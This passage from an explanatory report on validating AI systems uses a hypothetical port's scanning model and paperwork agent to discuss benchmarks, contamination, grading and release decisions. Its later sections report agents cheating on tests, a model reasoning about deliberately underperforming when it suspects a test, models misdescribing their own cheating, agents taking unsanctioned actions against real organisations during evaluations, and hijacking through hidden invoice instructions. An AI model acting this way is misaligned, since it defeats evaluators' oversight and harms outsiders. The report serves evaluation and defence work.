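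The port can shorten the trial by planting containers with deactivated weapons in ordinary traffic without telling the inspectors. Since it knows how many it planted, it needs only about 97 for each group. At one planted container a day, the trial takes just over six months. But one alarm in 71 would then be real instead of one in 211, which might make inspectors more alert than usual. Planting containers less often would make the trial more realistic but longer.

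### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals.

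Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In the Michigan study, it was 0.63. The model raised alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709, so about 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. Of the 843 patients it caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. The hospital would have had to deal with 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment the model might have speeded up.

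The gap between the two AUC figures came mainly from definitions. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and removed scores from after treatment had begun. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that researchers also suspect some of the model's inputs reflected doctors' suspicions. A patient usually has a blood culture because somebody already suspects an infection. The port would make the same mistake if its model used customs officers' holds as an input, because the model could score well on old records while only repeating what inspectors already knew.

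In 2022, Epic released a replacement model that combines many decision trees and that hospitals can tune on their own records. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it had also adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new model on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems, with the old model running silently beside it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Tuttle, Maas and colleagues ran an untuned copy of the new model silently at three hospitals near Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, preprint, 2026).

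| Test | Model | AUC | Share of alerts that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | First | 0.63 | 12% |
| Four health systems | First | 0.65 to 0.84 | 7 to 14% |
| Four health systems | Second | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13 to 26% |
| Boston area, counted by patient | Second, untuned | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Boston area, counted by prediction | Second, untuned | 0.62 | 4% |

The new model beat the old one at every site, but the results varied widely between hospitals. To catch 60 per cent of cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

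The last two rows describe the same model in the same hospitals. Counting by patient uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest of the whole stay for patients who never had it. Counting by prediction checks the scores hour by hour against whether sepsis followed within eight hours. This is closer to a nurse's experience of the alerts, and it gives 24 false alerts for each true one, compared with 6 when counting by patient. The two studies also disagree about silencing repeat alerts, a common remedy. Wong and colleagues recommend it to reduce the burden, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53. Early false alarms had suppressed later warnings that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. A hospital would have to test the silencing rule along with the model.

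The new model's alerts were live during Wong and colleagues' study, which created a further problem. Their definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can help the patient meet the definition, and the alert is then counted as correct. They found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely. Running the model silently, with its alerts hidden from doctors, avoids this problem.

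None of these studies measured whether patients did better. A randomised project at MetroHealth in Cleveland came closer. It used Epic's first warning system in an emergency department and sent alerts to pharmacists as well as doctors. Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that patients received antibiotics faster and had better outcomes. The result comes from one hospital, but it suggests that a model with poor scores can still be useful if the right people receive its alerts and act on them.

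### The Swedish screening trial

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this with an arrangement in which an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The system also marked suspicious areas for the readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two arrangements. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results.

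The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. Some of these are cancers that screening missed. Because the groups were randomly assigned, they should have begun with similar numbers of cancers, and a worse method would have left more to appear later.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
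| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The researchers decided in advance that the new method would count as no worse if its interval cancer rate was at most 20 per cent higher. The measured rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the method narrowly passed. The difference, 82 cases against 93, could easily be chance, and the evidence does not support headlines that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12 per cent. The higher detection rate is better supported statistically, but some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The clearest gain was a 44 per cent reduction in the radiologists' reading work, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

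This trial is much stronger evidence than the sepsis studies because it tested the radiologists and the model together. If automation bias made some readers careless, the interval cancer results already include the effects. But the trial tested only one product in one country, and AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes it as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results.

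The port has no equivalent of an interval cancer, because it seldom learns about contraband that gets through. It has to rely instead on planted containers and on opening released containers at random.

### What the Department of Defense requires

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has set formal rules for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems since 9 December 2024. DOT&E, whose staff the department has since cut, issued the manual. It focuses on models that learn from labelled examples, like the port's, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature.

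The manual goes well beyond a model's accuracy. If it applied to the port, the tests might look like this:

| What testers must evaluate | A possible test at the port |
|---|---|
| Performance on data that developers have never had, including erroneous inputs | Sequestered scans, some blurred or cut off |
| The model inside the full system | Live scanners, gates and inspectors, on the port's own computers |
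| Whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions | Inspectors guess which of 50 scans the model will flag, and say why |
| Whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it | The model stops flagging anything, and testers time how long inspectors take to notice |
| Instructions and resources for users | A new inspector runs a shift with only the written guide |

Testers must also have access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. Programme managers must plan for monitoring after release, and the independent test data should grow over time. For rare or dangerous conditions, the manual calls for simulation that combines real people and equipment with virtual ones.

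It leaves each testing organisation to define an adequate test, so it sets no minimum number of users or shifts. A test with three expert inspectors on a quiet morning might satisfy the wording of several rows in the table.

*Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. It recommends that programme offices revise these measures with testers and operators from early in development, and that operators work alongside the developers.

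Josh Wallin, who wrote the report, gave an example to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A program from DARPA, the department's research agency, easily beat a human pilot in simulated dogfights. When DARPA put it in a real aircraft, where a test pilot could take control, the pilots kept switching it off. The manoeuvres that had impressed people in simulation often made the pilots intervene. The simulated victories had measured how well the program fought when nobody could interrupt it. Testing it with pilots earlier might have led the developers to change the manoeuvres or explain them to the pilots.

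### When realistic trials are too slow or too dangerous

The MASAI researchers enrolled their first participant in April 2021 and published the final results in January 2026. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) notes that they tested version 1.7.0 of the product. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, expects updates to military AI to arrive within hours or days, which is too fast for any organisation to run a five-year trial of each one.

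The port may not have to repeat the trial for every new version, because the model changes much faster than the people who use it. A trial mainly establishes how inspectors respond to flags of a certain kind and frequency. If a new version produces a similar number of alarms in the same display, the port can run it silently beside the old one, compare the two on the same containers, and rely on the earlier trial for how inspectors will respond. It should repeat the trial if the alarms double or the display changes. This reasoning could still fail if the new version makes errors that look absurd to inspectors, who might stop trusting it even though its error rates had improved.

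A trial team can also publish its results in stages. The MASAI team published its figures on cancer detection and workload before the interval cancers were known. A staged introduction can itself serve as a trial at little extra cost. If twenty ports are to receive the model over a year, an evaluation body can randomise the order and compare the ports that have the model with those that don't yet have it.

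When a test would be dangerous, the port can use deactivated weapons, and an air force can put a safety pilot on board. Such precautions may limit what the test reveals. When DARPA's test pilots switched the program off, they ended the test, so nobody learned whether the manoeuvre would have worked. CNAS proposes that the department adapt its safety rules for tests of uncrewed systems, where a failure may destroy expensive equipment but poses a different risk to human life. Testers could then let more failures happen without intervening.

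For some uses, such as defence against a missile attack, testers cannot stage the real event and have to rely on exercises with real crews and simulated attacks. Shanahan suggested that in wartime, specially qualified people in each unit might do some of the testing, but warned that rushing systems into the field to keep up with China would be risky. The port's calculation shows a weakness in exercises. A crew in an exercise expects an attack, and most of its alarms are part of one, while in service nearly every alarm may be false. To find out how the crew would treat a real warning, testers would have to include long quiet shifts and false alarms at the rate expected in service, which would make the exercise slow again.

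## Testing general-purpose models and agents

The port's scanning model does one job, so testers know what to collect and what to count. Suppose the port also wants a language model to check paperwork. The model would read each container's customs declaration, invoices and emails, look up the exporter in company registers, and recommend whether inspectors should hold or release the container. Developers call such a system an agent because it uses tools and chooses each next step based on the results.

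The vendor sells the same model to hospitals, law firms and programmers. Nobody can list everything it might do, so no set of test tasks can cover it all. The port can rely on general tests of the model for abilities and faults that matter wherever people use it, or it can test the agent on customs papers. Many buyers can share the results of general tests, but a high score in programming is weak evidence that the agent can spot forged invoices. A test on customs papers is much more informative for the port, but the port would need another test if its staff began using the model to plan patrols.

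### Defining the claim

In January 2026 the US standards institute, NIST, released draft guidance on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software grades automatically. The draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, has three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in its guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

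Both documents start with the purpose of the test. "The agent understands customs work" is too vague to test. The port could instead claim that the agent recommends holding at least 90 per cent of declarations that contain a false statement and at most 5 per cent of honest ones, given read-only access to two company registers and at most $1 of computing per container.

Claims that compare models need a different kind of test. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart at NIST (CAISSI, known as CAISI until autumn 2026) jointly found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed US models in cyber capability. For a comparison like this, testers must grade every model in the same way, but they don't need a pass mark. The port does, because it has to decide whether to use the agent.

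Testers then ask about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. If the vendor offers the agent's score on a multiple-choice exam in customs law, the port learns little about whether the agent would notice an invoice that lists 400 tractors but the weight of 40. Scores can differ widely from real ability even when the tasks look realistic. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that software maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed a programming benchmark based on real faults in their software.

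The International Network also recommends measuring the parts of an ability separately. If the agent misses a false weight because it cannot read a blurred page, a better scanner might solve the problem. The Network warns that automatic grading can tempt evaluators to measure whatever software can easily score. At the port, that might mean checking whether the agent's answer was "hold" and ignoring whether its explanation would help an inspector.

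### Broken tasks

For about 18 months, developers of leading models used SWE-bench Verified to measure programming ability. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a description of a real software fault and the code from before the repair. The model has to fix the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4 per cent of them:

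| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details of one particular solution and fail other correct ones | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests import a function by a name that the description never gives, so a programmer who fixed the fault with a differently named function would fail.

The audit covered only tasks that a strong model struggled with, so 59.4 per cent is not the rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4 per cent of the 500. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score

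(500 − 82)/500 = 83.6 per cent.

The best published score was 80.9 per cent, which left almost no room for legitimate improvement. OpenAI selected tasks that o3 failed, so it was unlikely to find the opposite fault, tests that pass wrong solutions.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later found serious flaws in about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. Expert review before release was evidently not enough to catch them. The port should have customs officers work through a sample of its own test tasks under the same conditions as the agent, then re-examine every task that all the strong models fail and a sample of those they all pass.

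### Tasks the model has already seen

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test tasks or their answers. OpenAI checked for it by having one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns for each task. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their official fixes, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. If it solved all 31 from memory, contamination raised its score by 6.2 percentage points.

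The port's archive has the same weakness. A fraud case that ended in court may be in the training data, along with the verdict. Suppose the agent catches 92 per cent of false declarations in published cases but 81 per cent in last month's unpublished cases. The new cases may be harder, but the port should still plan on 81 per cent, because its future cases will also be new.

Evaluators increasingly keep their tasks secret. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that grades models on data reserved for the purpose (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*), starting with models that handle both images and text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). DualChem, the first benchmark from CAISSI's partnership with Scale AI, also uses held-out questions (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). But if the model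 runs on the vendor's computers, each test sends the questions to the vendor. The port needs a contract that forbids the vendor from keeping the questions, and should still replace some of them regularly.

### Eliciting the model's full ability

A language model's score depends heavily on its instructions, its tools and how long it is allowed to work. Elicitation means adjusting these until the model shows the ability the test is meant to measure. Without it, testers may blame the model for failures caused by the set-up. According to Kirgis and colleagues, tool errors account for more than half the failed tasks in some evaluations, and adding a missing tool often raises performance by more than 10 per cent.

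They also examined a benchmark in which agents handle requests from airline customers. One of its measures counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused this measure to understate leading agents' performance by nearly 50 per cent.

The choice of measure matters too. Suppose the port's agent handles a certain kind of declaration correctly 90 per cent of the time, and its attempts are independent. Then

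chance that all five attempts succeed: 0.9⁵ = 59 per cent

chance that at least one succeeds: 1 − 0.1⁵ = 99.999 per cent.

The port handles each declaration once, so the relevant figure is the 90 per cent success rate on a single attempt. A tester who wants to know whether criminals could use the model to break into a computer should measure the chance of at least one success in many attempts, because criminals can try again. The tester should also give the model a large computing budget. Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which cyber agents kept improving by roughly equal steps each time their budget was multiplied by the same factor. A finding that a model cannot do something is therefore of little use unless the tester states how much computing the model had.

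Elicitation can also make a score too high. Suppose the port tries 20 sets of instructions on the same 100 declarations. If every set has a true success rate of 80 per cent and their results vary independently, the best will score about 87 per cent by luck. The International Network calls reporting results from the data used for tuning one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests dividing the tasks into three separate groups: two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score.

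With 400 declarations, the port might use 4 to explore, 300 to tune and 96 for the final test. If the agent gets 90 per cent of those 96 right, the margin of error is about 6 points either way. If the port instead used 100 for tuning and 296 for the final test, the margin would fall to 3.4 points. The network offers its percentages only as a rule of thumb. For a high-consequence decision, a larger final test is usually more useful than extra tuning.

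### Grading with another model

A program can check whether the agent said "hold", but a person or another language model has to judge whether the agent's written reason is sound. A language model can grade thousands of answers cheaply. The International Network asks evaluators to compare the model's grades with human judgements on a representative sample.

Suppose customs officers find that the grader accepts 95 per cent of sound reasons and 20 per cent of unsound ones. If q is the true share of sound reasons, the grader will accept

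0.95 × q + 0.20 × (1 − q).

The port can reverse this to estimate q:

q = (share accepted − 0.20)/0.75.

If the grader accepts 87.5 per cent of the agent's reasons, the true share of sound reasons is about 90 per cent. But the grader's error rates may change with the agent. Suppose a new version writes longer and more confident explanations, and the grader accepts 40 per cent of its unsound reasons. If 70 per cent of the new version's reasons are sound, the grader accepts 78.5 per cent, and the old correction wrongly puts the sound share at 78 per cent. The port therefore has to repeat the human check for each version it compares. Using several graders and examining their disagreements helps, though graders built on similar models may all accept reasons that are fluent but unsound.

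### Repeated answers and new questions

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, even with settings meant to remove randomness. Evaluators therefore often run each task several times. The extra runs, like repeated scans of one container, do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few different tasks.

Suppose the port has 100 declarations. The agent always judges half of them correctly, and judges each of the others correctly 60 per cent of the time, so its average is 80 per cent. The variance between declarations is 0.04, and the average variance between repeated answers is 0.12. With n declarations and m runs of each, the standard error is

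√(0.04/n + 0.12/(n × m)).

| Test | Total runs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 declarations, once each | 100 | ±7.8 points |
| 100 declarations, ten times each | 1,000 | ±4.5 points |
| 1,000 declarations, once each | 1,000 | ±2.5 points |

With the same amount of computing, the port gains more from testing new declarations than from repeating the original 100. No number of repeats can bring the margin below 3.9 points.

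Nobody knows the two variances in advance, so NIST recommends estimating them with generalised linear mixed models, a standard statistical method that treats the difficulty of each question and the randomness of each answer as separate quantities. NIST demonstrated the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The difficulty estimates are also useful because a question that strong models fail more often than weak ones may have a wrong answer key.

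### Reading transcripts for cheating

A transcript records everything that happened during an agent's attempt at a task, including the instructions it received, its commentary, its commands and their results. In late 2025, CAISI published a review of transcripts from its own past evaluations. The review is a useful example of method because CAISI was looking for faults in its own tests.

The reviewers first had language models search the transcripts for suspicious behaviour, using deliberately broad criteria. People checked what the models flagged and used the mistakes to refine the criteria. The models became more reliable when reviewers gave them the intended solution and examples of what did and did not count. The centre combined several models' classifications, and people confirmed every successful case it reported.

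| Benchmark | How agents got round the task | Confirmed by CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench: 40 security puzzles | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | GPT-5 three times, o3 once |
| SWE-bench Verified: 498 of the programming tasks | Read a later version of the software that contained the repair | o3 in 2 tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | Wrote code that passed the tests without a real repair | o4-mini in 5 tasks |
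| CVE-Bench: 15 attacks on known software flaws | Caused the required effect without using the flaw | Five models, in several tasks |

On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o had to make a server stop responding by exploiting a particular flaw. It flooded the server with data instead, and the grading program counted that as a success. CAISI also found that it had left the answer to one puzzle in a file that agents could open.

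Successful cheating was rare on most of the benchmarks, so it is easy to overlook. If 5 transcripts out of 500 contain cheating and a tester reads 50 at random, the tester will miss all five about 59 per cent of the time. If a reviewing model flags all five, plus 10 per cent of the rest, a person who reads the 55 or so flagged transcripts will see every case.

CAISI then took coding tasks fully offline and limited security tasks to approved websites and software downloads. Some rules had been missing or too broad, so it rewrote the instructions to contain only rules it intended to enforce. NIST suggests that where violations are common, evaluators should add a grader that automatically fails any attempt that breaks the rules.

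### Three scores for one model

The models in CAISI's review are now old, and the problem has grown. METR, a research organisation that tests leading models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. To calculate it, METR has the model attempt more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*).

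GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depends on how METR scores such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
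| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Too far beyond the tasks to be reliable |

The way the port counts cheating changes its agent's measured success rate. Suppose that in 100 tests the agent succeeds without cheating in 60, fails without cheating in 25 and cheats in 15. Its success rate is 60 per cent if the port counts cheating as failure, 71 per cent (60/85) if it leaves those tests out, and 75 per cent if it counts them as successes. Counting them as failures may understate the agent's ability, because it might have succeeded without cheating. Leaving them out assumes that the agent cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out tests with cheating also removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

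METR, the outside evaluator, regarded none of its three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other scores that OpenAI had supplied from its own tests.

The 15 attempts matter to the port whatever their success rate, because an agent that breaks a rule to finish a test may do the same to clear a backlog of containers. Asking the agent about it afterwards is a weak safeguard. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on security tasks, and all five tried to cheat. When AISI asked them about it, their answers described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

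### Models that recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently because something in its input suggests that it is being tested. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. In one transcript, the model o3 reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty, and that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". In another case, it considered underperforming but eventually answered honestly. A grader that saw only the answers could not have distinguished the first case from ignorance, or known that the model had considered underperforming in the second.

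These examples come from transcripts, so they show that such reasoning occurs but not how often. They also come from a model that wrote its reasoning in readable form. The International Network cautions that a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, and that measuring this remains an open research problem. METR, which saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason extensively about the evaluation, says that if future models showed much less bad behaviour, it would worry that they had learned to hide it.

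Testers can at least remove the obvious signs that an agent is being tested. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a joint paper by AISI and CAISI, describes an evaluation in which agents were told that they would solve security tasks but not that they were being evaluated. The port could give its agent 200 sets of papers twice, once with file names such as "test_case_14" and invented companies, and once with realistic names. If the agent holds 180 of the false declarations in the first version and 165 in the second, the test-like details have made it look better than it is. If the totals match, the changed details probably don't matter much, but both versions may share a sign that nobody noticed. The port should therefore also run the agent silently on live papers and have officers check a random sample of its recommendations.

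### When the test environment leaks

A realistic test of an agent needs realistic tools, and mistakes with those tools can harm people outside the test. In July 2026 AISI was measuring the security skills of several models. It had given them internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' safety filters to see the models' full ability. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 instances in 122 attempts at two tasks (technical paper, quoted in Willison, 2026, *Incident Report*). The actions failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. Its security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July. Earlier that month, agents in an OpenAI evaluation had broken into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face.

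National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises practices for such work that three US agencies published in October. Testers should give each agent the least access it needs, run it on equipment that they discard after one use, and route all traffic through a monitored gateway that permits only listed destinations. They should be able to stop an agent quickly, and should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit any mistake in the set-up. This assumption changes how testers check their own work, because an agent may try hundreds of routes in an afternoon and find a wrongly configured firewall that might go unnoticed for months in ordinary software testing.

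Isolation makes a test less realistic. An agent without internet access may fail a task that it could do in practice, and AISI had opened the connection to avoid that error. Evaluators can make a closed environment more realistic by copying the necessary websites into it. The port should build a copy of its release system in which the command to open a gate only writes a line in a log. It should also remove working passwords and real email addresses from the test papers, so that a mistake in the network settings does not immediately affect an exporter.

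### Testing for hijacking

The paperwork agent reads documents that smugglers may have written. An exporter could add a line to an invoice telling the agent to recommend release, perhaps in white text that no inspector would see. In this kind of attack, called agent hijacking, instructions hidden in an input take over an agent's behaviour. The October guidance treats such behaviour as instructed, because an adversary asked for it, and separates it from actions that nobody requested. Testers should also count the two separately, since better document filtering could reduce hijacking without reducing unprompted rule-breaking.

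Before the test, the port should write down what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) keeps these three headings in the new draft of NIST's taxonomy. A smuggler at this port wants a container released, can write anything in the shipping papers, and may have bought access to the same model to practise on. Testers then take genuine papers for containers that should be held, insert instructions into a copy, and run the agent on both versions. If the agent holds the container when given the original papers but releases it when given the altered ones, the attack has worked. Testers should also check that any defence still lets legitimate shipments through, because an agent that holds every container whose papers include the word "release" would be useless.

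A low success rate may not be good enough. If 2 per cent of attempts work, and each is independent, a smuggler who sends 50 consignments gets at least one through with probability

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64 per cent.

Even 150 attempts without a success would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the success rate is below about 2 per cent. The calculation also holds only if smugglers draw their attacks from the same range as the testers, but smugglers will keep using whatever works. Fixed lists of known attacks therefore go out of date quickly. Competitions in which outsiders devise new attacks on models and defences come closer to the real threat. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* describes them as a unique way to assess security.

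The port should repeat the test for each action the agent can take, because a false release and a leaked list of informants are different harms. It can prevent some of these harms without relying on the model. If an inspector has to approve any release the agent recommends, and the agent cannot access the informants' names, a successful hijacking does much less damage.

### Whether anyone can validate a general model

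A general-purpose model has no particular users or conditions of use, so strictly speaking nobody can validate it until someone specifies a use. A draft NIST framework from August 2026 likewise gives organisations a four-stage method for building assessments around their own objectives instead of using one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). An opinion article in War on the Rocks makes a practical case for use-specific testing in defence, arguing that reliability varies enormously by task and criticising the Department of Defense for relying on vendors' benchmarks.

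Testing a general-purpose model separately for each job takes a lot of work. In an older draft, NIST conceded that even with great effort it could not address every application individually. If the port's staff find 12 jobs for the model and each needs 300 test cases, the port has to prepare 3,600. Most small organisations could not do this, and many would probably use the model untested.

Some important questions also don't depend on the buyer's use, such as whether a model would help a novice make a chemical weapon. An uplift study tests this by comparing people who have the model with people who have only their usual resources, such as an internet search. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened draft guidance on these studies for comment on 24 November. An uplift study still assumes a use, the attacker's, but its result matters to anyone who might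 release or sell the model.

General tests are therefore better grounds for rejecting a model than for approving one. If an agent follows planted instructions in 30 per cent of general hijacking tests, the port should not let it control a gate, even if it reads invoices well. If the agent passes every test, the port still has to test it with the port's own documents, tools and staff, because it may fail on a document format that the general tests never included.

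The view that only a named use can be validated is therefore right about approval, and the port's approval should name the use it covers. For example, the port might approve the agent to recommend holds on dry general cargo based on English-language papers, with an inspector making the decision. The software should enforce these limits where possible, by rejecting papers in other languages and giving staff no open chat window. Otherwise, an inspector who finds the agent helpful with invoices may start asking it whether a leaking drum is safe to open.

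## Deciding on release, and testing again after every change

The port authority now has a detection rate with a margin of error, a list of packing methods that hide pistols from the scanning model, and a trial that compared inspectors with and without the model's flags. Somebody still has to decide whether to use the model, and how much evidence they should demand depends on what it will be used for.

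### Sorting uses by risk

The port might sort its possible uses into three tiers:

| Use of the model | Result of an error | Evidence the port requires | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose old scans for training new inspectors | A wasted lesson | The vendor's results and a spot check | Training manager |
| Set the order in which inspectors read scans, though they still read them all | Some hours of delay | Fresh test scans for each cargo group and a month of silent running | Head of inspections |
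| Decide which containers leave without an inspector looking at the scan | A weapon enters the country | All of the above, attacks on the model, a trial with inspectors and an assurance case | Port director |

The same model appears in every row, so the port has to approve each use of a model, not just the model itself. A use can also move into a higher tier without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the port approves the model only to set the reading order, but inspectors have time for just 4,500 of the day's 5,000 scans. The 500 containers that the model ranked lowest leave without anyone reading their scans. The model's ranking now determines which containers go unchecked, but the port collected its evidence for using the model to order a queue.

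US defence law has begun to require something similar. The advocacy group ARI reports that section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence act sets up a cross-functional team to write mandatory assessment rules for AI models, with the level of assessment tied to the risk of each use. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft of the following year's act, would extend this approach to weapons and to systems that recommend targets. Section 1513 would require the defence department to categorise these systems by factors such as autonomy, human involvement and operational consequence, but would let the department decide what evidence each category needs.

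### An assurance case for the port

For the top tier, the port needs an assurance case to explain how its separate test results together justify release. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes one method for writing it. The paper was written by staff at the Department of Defense's AI office and two research organisations that support it. Developers first state their claims and plan the evidence. They then test, fix faults and test again until the people affected accept the case, and after release they keep checking that it still holds. The main claim for every system is that, within its defined scope, it will do what people intend without unacceptable risk for as long as it is in use.

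Kapusta and colleagues want a single argument because separate reviews can miss faults that none of them covers. Security testers may look only for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks that a robot's machinery is reliable. Both could approve a robot that moves dangerously when somebody puts a misleading pattern in front of its camera. Separate reviews also make developers repeat tests and write several versions of the same report.

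The port's main claim might be that, for dry general cargo on its two types of scanner, inspectors with the model stop more contraband than they did before, without more delay than the port can manage. Four smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model flags at least 95% of contraband | A model below that limit would rarely do so well on fresh cases | It flagged 177 of 181 staged containers | Smugglers may pack better than the officers who staged them |
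| Inspectors act on the flags | Coin tosses decided which shifts saw flags, so the two groups were alike | They stopped 87 of 97 planted containers with flags and 73 of 97 without | One alarm in 71 was real during the trial, but only one in 211 is real in service |
| Scans outside the operating conditions reach an inspector | The monitor that controls the gate has only 16 combinations of conditions | Testers ran all 16 | A pistol in ordinary cargo breaks no condition |
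| The port will notice if the model gets worse | Planted containers reveal misses that would otherwise go unseen | Staff plant one a day | They plant what smugglers have done before |

The doubts are part of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the port has done all it intends to do. The port should also quantify that risk. At the port's present traffic and base rate, about 182 contraband containers arrive each year. If inspectors stop 90 per cent of them with the model, about 18 get through, compared with 46 when inspectors worked alone and stopped 75 per cent. Since the 90 per cent comes from only 97 planted containers, the true number that get through could plausibly be between 10 and 33.

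The director should sign a record that gives this range, lists the doubts and has an expiry date. The vendor profits from release, and the testers have no budget to reduce the risk, so neither should accept the risk on the port's behalf. An outside evaluation body may also have the power to stop a release.

Kapusta and colleagues set no acceptable level of performance or risk, and they do not specify who should review or accept the case. They have developers set the criteria by which others express confidence in the system. The method can therefore fit many kinds of project, but it allows developers, who have the most to gain from release, to write the rules for it. The port can avoid this by fixing its own criteria before it sees any results.

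### Attacking the case

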